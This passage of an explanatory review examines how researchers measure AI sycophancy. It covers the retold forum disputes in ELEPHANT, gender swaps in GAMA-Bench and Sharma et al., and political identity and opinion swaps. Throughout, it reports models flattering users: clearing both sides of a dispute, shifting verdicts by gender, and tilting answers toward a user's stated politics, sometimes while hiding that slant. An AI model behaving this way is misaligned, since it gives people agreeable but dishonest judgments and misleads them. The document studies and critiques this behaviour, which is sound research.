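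All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether models accept a moral position more readily when it comes from the user than from another AI. GPT-4o accepted the position 44% of the time when it came from the user and 17% when it came from the other AI. In five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, the source mattered much less.

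Current models can still differ widely on factual questions. When Shapira and colleagues had the user suggest an answer that contradicted the model's own, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. Half of these suggestions were correct, and Opus 5 also accepted corrections from reliable sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Its low rate of agreement with users therefore partly reflects a general reluctance to change its answers.

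## Retelling the dispute from the other party's side

The assistant saw both sides of the bets and the Wikipedia quarrels, but people who ask an assistant about a conflict normally give only their own. To imitate this with a retelling, the researcher takes one party's first-person account, writes a second account of the same events with the other party as narrator, and gives each to the assistant in a separate conversation. This design is the closest to ordinary use but the least controlled, because the two prompts differ in much more than who the user is.

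### 1,591 retold forum posts

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built the main set of such pairs for *ELEPHANT*, starting with 2,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole with the verdict NTA. They kept only the posts in which GPT-4o judged the other person to be clearly in the wrong. GPT-4o then rewrote each post from that person's perspective, unless there was no other person or the result would make no sense. This left 1,591 pairs.

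In one pair, the original poster had refused to help her mother after the mother said "you know nothing". In the retelling, the mother asks whether she was wrong to tell her daughter, "You know nothing, you are young and stupid". Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother, while GPT-4o cleared both. GPT-4o's one-word verdict on the mother was more lenient than its full reply to her, which called her words unkind and suggested an apology.

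Cheng and colleagues say the model that filtered the posts was validated, but they mention no human check of the retellings in their description of the dataset. They acknowledge the use of machine-written posts as a "key limitation".

Another problem is that any retellings following the rewriting instructions literally would inflate the sycophancy score. The researchers told GPT-4o to replace "Am I the asshole?" with a question about whether "this person" was the asshole "for doing this to me". Answering NTA to that question would clear the original poster, so a consistent judge that sided with the poster would answer NTA to both versions and be counted as sycophantic. Most of the retellings the paper prints avoid this problem because the new narrator asks about their own conduct instead.

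### Verdicts from 11 models

Between March and September 2025, Cheng and colleagues put both versions to 11 models, once each, and told them to answer only YTA or NTA. On average, the models cleared both tellers in 48% of pairs. The table gives all the outcomes in percent:

| Model | Cleared both | Cleared only the original poster | Cleared only the other party | Blamed both | No usable verdict on at least one version |
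|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15 | 27 | 3 | 4 | 51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 41 | 16 | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 73 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 56 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 49 | 6 | 36 | 7 | 1 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 56 | 8 | 28 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67 | 20 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 67 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
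| Llama-3-8B | 68 | 5 | 16 | 2 | 10 |
| Average | 48 | 24 | 14 | 5 | 9 |

Claude and Gemini share the best score, but for different reasons. Claude gave two usable verdicts in only half the pairs, and it cleared both tellers in 31% of those. Gemini blamed both tellers far more often than any other model. GPT-5 scored slightly worse, but it cleared only the original poster, as the dataset expects, in 73% of pairs, compared with 41% for Gemini.

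A model can get a perfect score without judging well. Cheng and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B to be less sycophantic, and one version never cleared both narrators in the same dispute. But it gave no usable verdict in 75% of pairs and blamed both narrators in 23%.

Qwen cleared the other party in almost every pair but the original poster in only 62%. Mistral-7B, Llama-4-Scout and Llama-3-8B also cleared the other party more often. Favouritism towards the user cannot explain this gap, because each narrator is the user in their own version. GPT-4o may have argued the other party's side better than the forum's posters argued their own.

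The ranking also changed in a similar test by Cheng and colleagues, which used 858 stories in which somebody breaks a cultural norm. The person who broke the norm and the person who took offence each told the story and ended with a question such as "Am I right?", and the researchers counted how often a model said "Yes" to both. DeepSeek's rate fell from 65% on the forum pairs to 11%, while Gemini's rose from 15% to 49%. The two tests used different disputes and different answer words, so either could be the cause.

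### Newer models and the stages of training

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* used 1,000 of the forum pairs to test newer models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both tellers in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface but in 43% through the consumer chat site. High rates therefore persist in the models of 2025, and the way people access a model can change its rate by about half.

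*Don't Blame The Preferences*, from November 2026, ran all 1,591 pairs on three small open models at successive stages of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers, and after that they train it on preferences, meaning choices between better and worse answers. The table shows how often each version cleared both tellers:

| Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Released version |
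|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.1% | 71.0% | 47.0% | 60.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 76.3% | 97.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

In these models, the sycophancy rate was already high after fine-tuning, before preference training. Researchers commonly blame preference training for sycophancy, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Here it raised the rate by 6.5 points in OLMo and 1.9 in Tülu, and lowered it by 24 points in SmolLM3. Some of SmolLM3's drop may be due to missing verdicts, which count as non-sycophantic. On a separate set of posts, the share without a usable verdict rose from 10.9% to 17.4% at the same stage.

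The base models gave almost every post the same label, so their scores reflect a bias toward a label rather than a judgment of anyone's conduct. The released version of Tülu may have a similar bias, since it also cleared 99.4% of 2,000 posters whom the forum had found at fault. A model that answered NTA at random 69% of the time would clear both tellers in 48% of pairs, the same as the average in ELEPHANT. Using different answer words, or asking which party was at fault, would help distinguish this bias from favouritism toward the narrator.

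### Disputes in which nobody was at fault

Favouring both tellers is consistent if neither did anything wrong, as with the mother and teenage child who each described the same evening, although *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* claims that it "requires inconsistent moral judgments". In one of ELEPHANT's pairs, an aunt asks whether she was wrong not to give her niece money for graduation, and the niece asks whether she was wrong to feel disappointed. These are separate questions, so NTA is a sensible answer to both.

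GPT-4o's filter was supposed to remove such disputes, but filtering and rewriting together removed only about a fifth of the posts. The answer format also excludes NAH (nobody at fault), the verdict GPT-4o gave when it could reply freely to a woman who wanted her boyfriend to keep his location switched on.

A better question would be whether the fault lies with the narrator, the other party, both or neither. An assistant that answered "neither" to both tellers would be consistent, but one that blamed only the other party each time would contradict itself, because Sam and Robin cannot each be solely to blame for the same conduct. Counting only these contradictions would avoid the objection.

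GPT-5's results suggest that the objection does not explain most of the high scores. GPT-5 blamed the narrator of the retelling in about 74% of pairs, even though it had only that narrator's account. Unless GPT-5 is much too harsh, most retellings contain visible wrongdoing. Llama-3-8B cleared both narrators in 68% of pairs, and GPT-5 cleared only the original poster in 73%. These groups must overlap in at least 41% of all pairs (68 + 73 − 100), where Llama cleared a narrator whom GPT-5 blamed after reading the same text.

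### One-sided accounts as evidence

Even when one party is clearly at fault, a judge who hears only Robin has different evidence from a judge who hears only Sam. Suppose that exactly one of the flatmates is at fault and each is equally likely to be innocent. An innocent person writes an account that favours them with probability 0.9. A guilty person does so with probability 0.6, because some of them admit what they did. After reading one favourable account, a fair judge calculates:

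P(innocent | favourable account) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

The judge gives Robin a 0.6 chance of being innocent after hearing only Robin, and gives Sam the same chance after hearing only Sam. The two chances can add up to 1.2 without contradiction because each depends on a different account. If the judge has to answer YTA or NTA, NTA is the more likely answer both times.

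The same assumptions give the score that this judge would get on retold pairs. An unfavourable account leaves its teller only a 0.2 chance of being innocent, so the judge blames them. If the flatmates write independently, the results are:

| Verdicts | Calculation | Share of disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Clears both | 0.9 × 0.6 | 54% |
| Clears only the innocent party | 0.9 × 0.4 | 36% |
| Clears only the guilty party | 0.1 × 0.6 | 6% |
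| Blames both | 0.1 × 0.4 | 4% |

A judge with no bias towards the user would therefore clear both tellers more often than the average model in ELEPHANT did. The probabilities are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If guilty people wrote favourable accounts only 30% of the time, the judge would clear both in 27% of disputes. Without knowing how much people slant their accounts, a researcher cannot tell whether 48% is above the fair rate, or by how much.

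Ye and colleagues describe a definition of sycophancy that takes this into account. A model is sycophantic to the extent that it moves further towards the user's position than a rational agent would on the same evidence. In this example, an assistant that gave each flatmate a 0.6 chance of being innocent would be fair, and one that gave each of them 0.8 would be sycophantic. Both would answer NTA twice, so a researcher could not use the one-word answers to tell them apart. Asking for probabilities would show the difference, but the researcher would still have to work out the rational figure, and Ye and colleagues note that it is unclear how to do this.

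How strongly the objection applies to ELEPHANT depends on what GPT-4o changed when it rewrote each post, with only the original to work from. If it kept all the facts and changed only the narrator, both versions would contain much the same evidence about what happened. In one pair, it kept the mother's insult to her daughter. In another, the original poster objects that their mother-in-law screamed at their wife until she took a crying baby out of his car seat on the highway. The mother-in-law's version opens by asking whether she was wrong to yell at a son-in-law who "refused to do anything" to calm the baby. That question doesn't mention the car seat. Cheng and colleagues do not report how often such facts were left out. Rewording can also change a verdict even when all the facts are kept.

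### Human judges and the missing side

The most direct way to establish a fair rate would be to give the same pairs to people. ELEPHANT assumes that people would endorse only one side of each conflict, but it has no human verdicts on the retellings. The forum's readers saw only the original posts, so they too had heard only one side when they cleared the person who told it. A researcher could show the originals to one group and the retellings to another, and count how often the majority in each group cleared the teller. If both tellers were cleared in 30% of pairs, differences in evidence could account for that much, and the other 18 points would need another explanation. Forum readers often find the poster at fault, so people can resist a one-sided account.

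Another solution is to give the assistant both accounts. If Robin and Sam each write an account in their own favour, the two cancel out and a fair judge returns to a probability of one half, whoever is the user. The models Christian and Mazor tested still favoured the user under this design. But the design no longer tests the common situation in which the assistant hears from only one party.

A researcher who wants to keep that situation can score whether the assistant points out that it has heard only one side. Experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues rated failing to offer other viewpoints on a subjective matter as sycophantic (1.11 on average), not far below shifting to match the user's stance on a conflict. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined 72 replies from GPT, Claude and Gemini about ambiguous social situations. The models overwhelmingly settled on one interpretation, and they sided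 with the narrator more often when the account was in the first person. Some replies hedged but still supported a single conclusion. A scorer should therefore check whether the verdict becomes less certain, not just whether the reply mentions the missing side.

This scoring should not penalise the assistant for warmth either. In free replies, the models tested in ELEPHANT validated both tellers' feelings in 60% of pairs. Pulipaka and colleagues criticise the benchmark's single-reply scores for treating warmth as sycophancy. They consider the paired verdicts a more direct test of whether a model endorses whoever is asking.

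### The same pairs in the third person

To try to reduce sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues also rewrote both versions of each pair in the third person, changing "I" to "someone". The average rate at which models cleared both tellers rose from 48% to 54%, though it should have fallen if models had cleared them mainly because the teller was the user. GPT-4o's rate fell from 40% to 35%, but GPT-5's rose from 22% to 36% and Qwen's from 62% to 98%.

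The rewriting did not fully hide the user. Models often still addressed the person in the story as "you", perhaps because someone who asks whether "this person" was in the wrong may well be asking about themselves. Still, the result suggests that much of the 48% comes from the slant of the accounts or a tendency to answer NTA.

If two flatmates each asked an assistant about a dispute like these, the average model would tell both of them that they were not at fault about 48% of the time. Each might then see less reason to apologise, whatever the reason for the leniency. This is good evidence that a verdict based on one person's account is a poor way to settle a quarrel. It does not show how much of the leniency is due to that person being the user, because the story changed along with the narrator.

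## Swapping the genders of the narrator and the other party

When a researcher retells a quarrel between a husband and wife from the other spouse's side, the user's gender changes as well as their side of the quarrel. If the assistant's verdict also changes, it may be favouring whoever is asking, or it may be treating men and women differently. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in a test of relationship advice by keeping the same speaker in every version of a prompt and changing only whether the speaker assumed they were right. But it could not score whether a model would side with both partners, because no prompt was written from the other partner's side.

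An attribute swap tests the effect of gender directly, by changing only whether each party is a man or a woman.

### Early results on couples and moral stories

Two studies from 2024 found that models tended to favour women. Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, described 29 disagreements between married couples in the third person and asked 13 models which spouse was right. They tried men's, women's and gender-neutral names in every combination. All the models favoured women over people with neutral names, and people with neutral names over men. The published scores imply that GPT-4o sided with the woman in about 60% of disagreements between a woman and a man.

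In *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements*, Bajaj, Lei and colleagues (2024) asked ten models whether the main character of a short story had acted morally. They used 908 pairs of stories, with a man as the main character in one story and a woman in the other. The answers differed in 6% to 24% of pairs, and most of the differences favoured the woman. These rates are probably higher than for ordinary stories, because Bajaj and colleagues selected stories on which a version of GPT-3.5 seemed likely to treat men and women differently.

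They also had a problem that affects any gender swap in a couple. When they changed only the main character's gender in a story about a date, the models commented on the characters' apparent homosexuality. They therefore changed both genders, which avoids the distraction but leaves two differences between the versions.

### The same misconduct by a man and a woman

In *Harsher on Male?* (June 2026), Si, Wang and colleagues tested ten newer models on 1,298 matched pairs, which they call GAMA-Bench. Every narrator has done something wrong, such as listening to a partner's private recordings or taking credit for a colleague's work. Language models wrote each scenario with placeholders for the two parties, and other models checked it for hints of gender. Another model then turned the scenario into a first-person post, and a program added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at the start.

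Some of the conflicts are between romantic partners (the intimate track), and the others are between colleagues, drivers or strangers (the public track). Each model answered every prompt once, in ordinary prose, and Gemini 3 Pro scored the replies on six measures. These are the averages for the ten models:

| Measure | Intimate, man | Intimate, woman | Public, man | Public, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
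| Condemning words or phrases | 9.4 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Sympathetic or excusing words or phrases | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Severity of the warning (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Share of the reply that empathises with the narrator | 11.7% | 20.7% | 16.7% | 20.8% |
| Share of the reply that corrects or lectures | 67.6% | 53.3% | 47.4% | 38.5% |
| Replies that put all the blame on the narrator | 82.8% | 59.8% | 69.1% | 62.8% |

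Full blame was more common for men than for women, by 23 percentage points in intimate conflicts and 6 points in public ones. All ten models blamed men more often in both kinds of conflict. The intimate gap ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. Kimi's small gap is weak evidence of fairness, because it put full blame on 96% of men and 88% of women, which left little room for a difference. The gaps tended to shrink as the misconduct became more serious, much as favouritism changes fewer verdicts in one-sided disputes.

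Neither a larger model nor longer reasoning removed the gap. In the intimate track, Qwen3-0.6B put full blame on 19% of men and 16% of women, while Qwen3-8B did so for 40% of men and 14% of women. The version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering had a gap of 38 points, compared with 26 for the version that answers directly.

In one published example, a truck driver blocks a narrow cliff road and pretends to have shaking hands so that the other driver will reverse. Kimi's reply to the woman praised "a masterclass in de-escalation", while its reply to the man included the criticism that "the manipulation is a problem". Si and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the effect, so it is not typical, and with only one reply to each prompt, the difference could be due to chance.

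In the intimate track, the genders of both the narrator and the other party change, since the man has a girlfriend and the woman has a boyfriend. In the public track, only the narrator's gender changes, and the other party remains "my coworker" or "the driver". The 23-point gap could therefore come from the narrator's gender, the partner's gender or both.

Even the public track doesn't completely hold the other party's gender constant, because a model can assume one. In another example, the narrator accuses a stranger in a park of secretly filming them. Doubao called the stranger "he" when the narrator was a woman and "this person" when the narrator was a man.

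### A scorer that knows the narrator's gender

Gemini 3 Pro, which scored the replies, was also given the original conflict and both parties' identities, so it could presumably tell whether the narrator was a man. It had to classify phrases as condemning or excusing the narrator, and many could do either. For example, saying that the narrator seems insecure can be a criticism or an excuse, depending on the context. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the ten models under test, and its own replies put full blame on men 22 points more often than on women in intimate conflicts. If it has the same bias when scoring, it could exaggerate the gap in every model's replies.

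Si and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4. The two scorers agreed on the direction of the gap in 97.5% of 120 comparisons, and the gap sizes they measured correlated at 0.96. This agreement rules out a quirk of one scorer, but both could still share a bias, and GPT-5.4's own replies also showed a 22-point gap.

A check with human readers is more informative. Three people compared 200 pairs of replies without seeing the prompts or being told the narrator's gender. Their majority judgment matched the scorer's in 76% to 83% of pairs on each of four measures. But Si and colleagues report only this agreement, not how often the readers found the reply to the man harsher. The readers and the scorer disagreed on 22% of pairs when judging full blame. If the scorer alone rated the reply to the man as harsher in most of those pairs, these disagreements could account for a large part of the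 gap.

The readers may also have been able to guess the gender, since Kimi's reply to the truck driver mentioned "the lady trucker". Scoring the replies with and without such clues would show how much of the gap comes from the scorer.

Reading the scorer's explanations is a poor substitute for running the swap. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose between two texts with invented labels for details such as the date or the author's gender or education. Date and education had particularly strong effects. Labelling a piece of creative writing as new instead of old shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, yet its explanations never mentioned the date.

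### All four combinations of gender

An earlier finding hinted that the other party's gender matters. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the ELEPHANT paper, examined forum posts where readers had judged the narrator to be at fault. Models wrongly excused the narrator more often than average when the post mentioned a husband or boyfriend, and less often when it mentioned a wife or girlfriend. But the posts described different conduct, and most narrators with wives are men, so the comparison could not show whose gender mattered.

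In October 2026, Sharma and colleagues separated the two by changing each party's gender independently. They took 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, each with exactly one other party, and had GPT-4o rewrite every post in all four combinations of gender. Four models then judged the narrator. They were told to answer YTA if the narrator or everyone was at fault, and NTA if only the other party or nobody was. These one-word verdicts need no scorer, which avoids the problem with GAMA-Bench's scoring.

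The table shows how often each model blamed the narrator, in percent. In the column headings, the narrator comes first. The last two columns give the average change in percentage points when the narrator or the other party becomes a woman:

| Model | Man, man | Man, woman | Woman, man | Woman, woman | Female narrator | Female other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −0.9 | +2.6 |
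| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 23 | 13 | 21 | −1.6 | +8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7 | 11 | 6 | 10 | −1.0 | +3.8 |
| Qwen-32B | 20 | 30 | 20 | 29 | −1.1 | +9.4 |

Making the narrator female and making the other party female both favoured women in every model, but the other party's gender had three to nine times as large an effect as the narrator's. The narrator's odds of being blamed fell by 9% to 52% when the narrator was female and rose by a factor of 2.7 to 9.2 when the other party was female. Averaged over both kinds of swap, however, the net shift towards women was only 1.7 to 5.2 points.

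In one post, the narrator refuses to move near a partner's university because of the rent and the student debt. When a male narrator's boyfriend became a girlfriend, three of the four models changed their verdict from NTA to YTA. GPT-5 mini now found both partners at fault, which the instructions counted as YTA, so some of the flips don't put all the blame on the narrator.

When swapping the genders changes a verdict, either of the two verdicts could be the mistake. Forum readers had blamed the narrator in 44% of the posts where Llama did so only when the other party was a woman, compared with 17% of the posts where its verdict never changed. In many posts in the first group, Llama may have been too lenient toward the narrator when the other party was a man, rather than too harsh when the other party was a woman.

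To explore why the verdicts changed, Sharma and colleagues asked the models to rate the other party on seven scales from 1 to 10 for 15% of the posts. When the other party became a woman, the models rated her about 0.3 to 0.55 points more sympathetic, more reasonable, and less responsible for the conflict. In three of the models, the verdict was generally more likely to turn against the narrator when the sympathy or reasonableness rating rose more. This fits the idea that models judge the narrator more harshly because they see the other party more favorably, but the ratings and verdicts could also have a common cause.

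### Checks on the rewritten posts

GPT-4o could have introduced unintended differences in its rewrites. Crowd workers gave 100 of the rewrites average scores of 4.2 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.4 for coherence. In about 3% of them, a majority of the workers found something inconsistent. In a manual audit of 50 rewrites, the other party had the intended gender in all of them, and the narrator did in 92%. If the narrator had the opposite gender in the remaining 8%, the true effect of the narrator's gender would be about a fifth larger than the measured one, which is far too little to explain the difference between the two effects.

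The rewriting rules can also change the narrator's role in the dispute. When the narrator's gender changed, so did the gender of any spouse outside the dispute, and a pregnancy moved to whichever of them was now the woman. In one example from the instructions to GPT-4o, the narrator's sister tells his pregnant wife to stop complaining. After the swap, the narrator is the pregnant woman, and her brother says it to her. Making the narrator the target of the remark could change the verdict by itself. Sharma and colleagues do not report how many posts changed in this way.

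They checked whether the results depend on romantic couples, where changing one person's gender turns a mixed couple into a same-sex one or the reverse. In the 6,855 posts that were clearly about other relationships, making the other party female still multiplied the odds of blame by 2.1 to 4.2. The effect of the narrator's gender also stayed in the same direction in all four models, though it fell just short of statistical significance in Qwen.

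In all four models, the other party's gender had a stronger effect in disputes about communication or relationships and a weaker effect in disputes about family. In two of the models, the shift towards women was also larger in disputes about housework than in other disputes, by 5 points for GPT-5 mini and 7 points for Qwen. A test based on quarrels like Robin and Sam's over the washing-up could therefore show more gender bias than one based on quarrels between siblings. The effect of the narrator's gender hardly varied with the subject of the dispute.

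### How much of the intimate gap comes from the partner

These results suggest a different reading of GAMA-Bench. The intimate track compares a man who has a girlfriend with a woman who has a boyfriend. In Sharma and colleagues' data, the equivalent is the difference between the "man, woman" and "woman, man" columns. Writing each combination as two letters, with the narrator first, that difference splits exactly into two parts:

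MW − WM = ½[(MM − WM) + (MW − WW)] + ½[(MW − MM) + (WW − WM)]

The narrator's effect is the change in score when only the narrator's gender changes, and the other party's effect is the change when only the other party's gender does. For GPT-5 mini, these effects are 1.6 and 8.1 points, for a total of 9.7. The other party's gender accounts for about five-sixths of that total, and for between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the total across the four models.

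If the same proportions applied to GAMA-Bench, about 17 to 21 of the 23 points would come from the partner's gender and 2 to 6 from the narrator's. In the public track, where only the narrator's gender changed, the gap was 6 points.

This agreement is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models, conflicts and measures. Si and colleagues explain the smaller public gap differently, saying that public conflicts give a model less insecurity or poor communication to cite when excusing the narrator. Their templates have placeholders for both parties, so they could test this by adding the two missing combinations to the intimate track.

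A general bias for or against same-sex couples would not distort the split. It would change MM and WW by the same amount, and each half of the formula adds one and subtracts the other, so the changes cancel. Only a difference in how a model treats male couples and female couples would distort the split.

The split makes no practical difference to a man who asks about a quarrel with his girlfriend, because both effects count against him, but it does change which users are at a disadvantage. GPT-5 mini blamed female narrators in disputes with women 21% of the time and male narrators in disputes with men 14% of the time, so it is not simply harsher on male narrators.

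### Why these results do not measure sycophancy

In both studies, the narrator is always the person being judged, and no prompt makes the other party the user, so the user-favouring gap cannot be calculated for either gender.

Lower blame for female narrators might mean that a model defers more to female users, or that it is more lenient towards women whoever is asking. Higher blame when the other party is a woman might reflect sympathy for her, or reluctance to side with the user against a woman. The results are also ambiguous because Sharma and colleagues asked the models whether "the narrator" of a "narrative" was at fault. Some replies address the narrator as "you" while others refer to "the narrator", so the models may not always have assumed that the narrator was the user.

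There is little other evidence on whether sycophancy varies with the user's gender. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports no significant association between demographic factors and two forms of sycophancy, agreeing with the user and adopting the user's perspective. A model could still side with men and women to different degrees in a dispute.

### Eight versions of one dispute

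A researcher can measure this by combining the gender swaps with a party swap. The names Robin and Sam are convenient because either can belong to a man or a woman, and pronouns can show which. Each dispute has eight versions, since each party has two possible genders and either party can be the user. The question should not single out one party, so the researcher asks which of them is being more unreasonable.

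Suppose an assistant follows a simple rule in an evenly balanced dispute. A woman gains 8 percentage points because of her gender. A male user gains 12 points for being the user, and a female user gains only 6. The assistant would then find for Robin in these percentages of runs:

| Robin | Sam | Robin is the user | Sam is the user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | 62 | 38 | 24 |
| Man | Woman | 54 | 36 | 18 |
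| Woman | Man | 64 | 46 | 18 |
| Woman | Woman | 56 | 44 | 12 |

In the column where Robin is the user, which corresponds to the design that Sharma and colleagues used, making Robin a woman raises Robin's support by 2 points, and making Sam a woman lowers it by 8. These effects are close to those in GPT-5 mini, which are 1.6 and 8.1 points. Someone who saw only this column might well conclude that the assistant is slightly more sycophantic towards women.

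The full table shows the opposite. When Robin is a woman, the assistant sides with her in 60% of runs on average if she is the user and 45% if Sam is, a gap of 15 points. When Robin is a man, the averages are 58% and 37%, a gap of 21 points. Being the user therefore helps men by 6 points more than women, which is the difference between the 12 and the 6 in the rule. Women still win slightly more often as users because the assistant's general preference for women outweighs this difference.

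The column in which Robin is the user is also compatible with no sycophancy. If the percentages were the same when Sam was the user, every gap would be zero, and Sam's gender would matter more than Robin's. GPT-5 mini's results could come from an assistant that is sycophantic or one that isn't, so they cannot show whether it favours male users, female users or neither.

Disputes between a man and a woman, such as quarrels between husbands and wives, cannot show whether an assistant is more sycophantic towards one gender, however many the researcher collects. The gap is 18 points in both of the mixed rows. Each party swap there replaces a male user with a female one or the reverse, so the gap adds together the assistant's favouritism towards the male user and towards the female user. Only the rows in which both parties have the same gender separate the two amounts, with a gap of 24 points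 for two men and 12 for two women.

Quarrels between flatmates, colleagues or siblings suit this design better than quarrels between couples, because any combination of genders would seem ordinary. Adding a blinded version for each combination would bring the total to 12 prompts per dispute and show whether the assistant prefers men or women when neither is identified as the user. In the example, the assistant would side with a female Robin against a male Sam in 58% of blinded runs, so the researcher could see directly that Robin gains 6 points from being the user. The comparison needs more disputes than an ordinary party swap, because the difference between two gaps varies more by chance than either gap alone. No published study appears to have run all eight unblinded versions.

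## Swapping the user's stated politics

A user's politics, unlike their gender, is a strong hint about their opinions, so researchers who swap the stated politics have to separate the effect of the political identity from the effect of any opinions the user states.

### Model-written biographies

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of the test in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They had a language model write short first-person biographies of liberals and conservatives. They put a biography before a political question with two possible answers, such as whether to prefer a bigger or smaller government, and counted how often the tested model picked the answer that the person described would probably give. Larger models picked that answer more often than smaller ones.

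The models date from 2022, so the experiment now matters mainly for its method. The method's weakness is that a biography names a political group but may also mention a home town, a job or opinions. If the answer changes, the researcher can't tell which detail changed it.

### Identity and opinion as separate signals

In August 2026, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested identity and opinion separately. They had GPT-4.1 write 450 dilemmas about US policy on the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, each with a short news item that contains evidence for both sides. In one item, stricter air-quality rules are followed by 22% more investment in renewable energy and a 12% rise in manufacturers' compliance costs. Thirteen models gave an opinion on each item under four conditions:

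| | No opinion | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| **No identity** | News item only (the baseline) | News item and a personal argument for one side |
| **Identity** | News item and a description of the user's voter group | News item, description and argument |

The descriptions cover nine groups of voters that the Pew Research Center identified in 2021, from the Progressive Left to the Faith and Flag Conservatives. When the opinion appears alone, it is a first-person argument for the left or the right, written to contain no clues about who is speaking.

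Three models scored each reply from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right) without seeing the user's identity or opinion. The shift is the score minus the baseline score, so a model's own political leaning does not count as sycophancy.

### The size of each shift

An identity alone moved all 13 models towards the politics of the group described. Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved furthest, by up to 9.0 points to the right for right-leaning groups and 7.0 to the left for left-leaning ones. A stated opinion also moved most of the models towards the user, but not the same models. The table shows the gap between each model's shift to the right and its shift to the left, for three models at the extremes:

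| Model | Identity alone | Opinion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi's negative figure means it moved away from the stated opinion, leaning left when the user argued for the right and vice versa. Someone who tested it only with stated opinions would have concluded that it resists its users, although, of the 13 models, it responded most to their identity.

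Models that were more sensitive to the identity signal tended to be less sensitive to the opinion signal, with a correlation of −0.76 between the two rankings. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be as weak as −0.35, but a strong positive one is very unlikely. The sizes of the numbers in the two columns are harder to compare. The identity figure seems to be the widest gap among nine groups, while the opinion figure compares only two arguments, so the identity figure was more likely to be large.

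Replies also showed fewer signs of adjustment when users stated an identity than when they stated an opinion. Scorers found that the share of replies treating one position as the only defensible one rose from 18% at baseline to 30% with an identity and 38% with an opinion. The share leaving out one side's facts rose from 9% to 20% and 28%, respectively. A user who has mentioned only their voter group may therefore have less reason to suspect that the answer has been adjusted for them.

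Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona of their own, to see whether it would reduce the user's influence on their answers. The persona changed where the answers fell on the scale but hardly changed how far a user could shift them. It accounted for at most 1.3% of the variation in the size of the shifts.

### Both signals together

When the prompt contained both an identity and an opinion, the average shift was 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model. In every model, this was well below the sum of the shifts from identity alone and opinion alone, which ranged from 6.6 to 10.5 points. The combined shift was usually close to the larger of the two separate shifts.

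One reason may be that the signals overlap, since a conservative argument about regulation adds little information about a user already identified as a committed conservative. The scale also stops at 10, so a shift of 9 leaves little room for a second shift.

Part of the shortfall arises because these averages ignore the direction of each shift. Suppose neither signal has any real effect, but any change to the prompt moves the score by 2 points on average, in a random direction. The separate shifts would then add up to 4, while the combined shift would be about 2. Identity and opinion also partly cancel out when they point in opposite directions. But the combined shift was smaller than the sum even when they agreed, so cancelling can't be the whole explanation, though random variation still could be. Comparing signed shifts separately for left and right would avoid both problems.

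When a user's stated politics conflicted with their argument, models sometimes shifted toward the stated politics. Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost 7 points to the right when a user described as a Committed Conservative argued for the left. This evidence is weaker than the results for single signals because the three scorers agreed less about these replies. Some of the arguments may also be mislabelled. One published example, an argument about parental leave labelled right-leaning, ends with the question of whether it is time to make paid leave "a right, not a favor". A model that moved left after reading it would have been following the user's actual opinion.

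### Age, race and opinions in a voter profile

The identity text contains much more than a political label. It describes Faith and Flag Conservatives as mostly white and 58% male, with a median age of 57, and many as living in rural areas. Because the experiment changes all of these traits together, a model that responded only to age or race would appear to respond to politics.

The same description contains opinions. According to it, the group restricts its support for abortion and same-sex marriage, 75% favour military strength over diplomacy, and many are hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. A fifth of the dilemmas are about diplomacy, so for some of them the "identity alone" condition more or less states the user's answer. A single line such as "I usually vote Republican" would test identity more cleanly, although it would probably produce a smaller shift.

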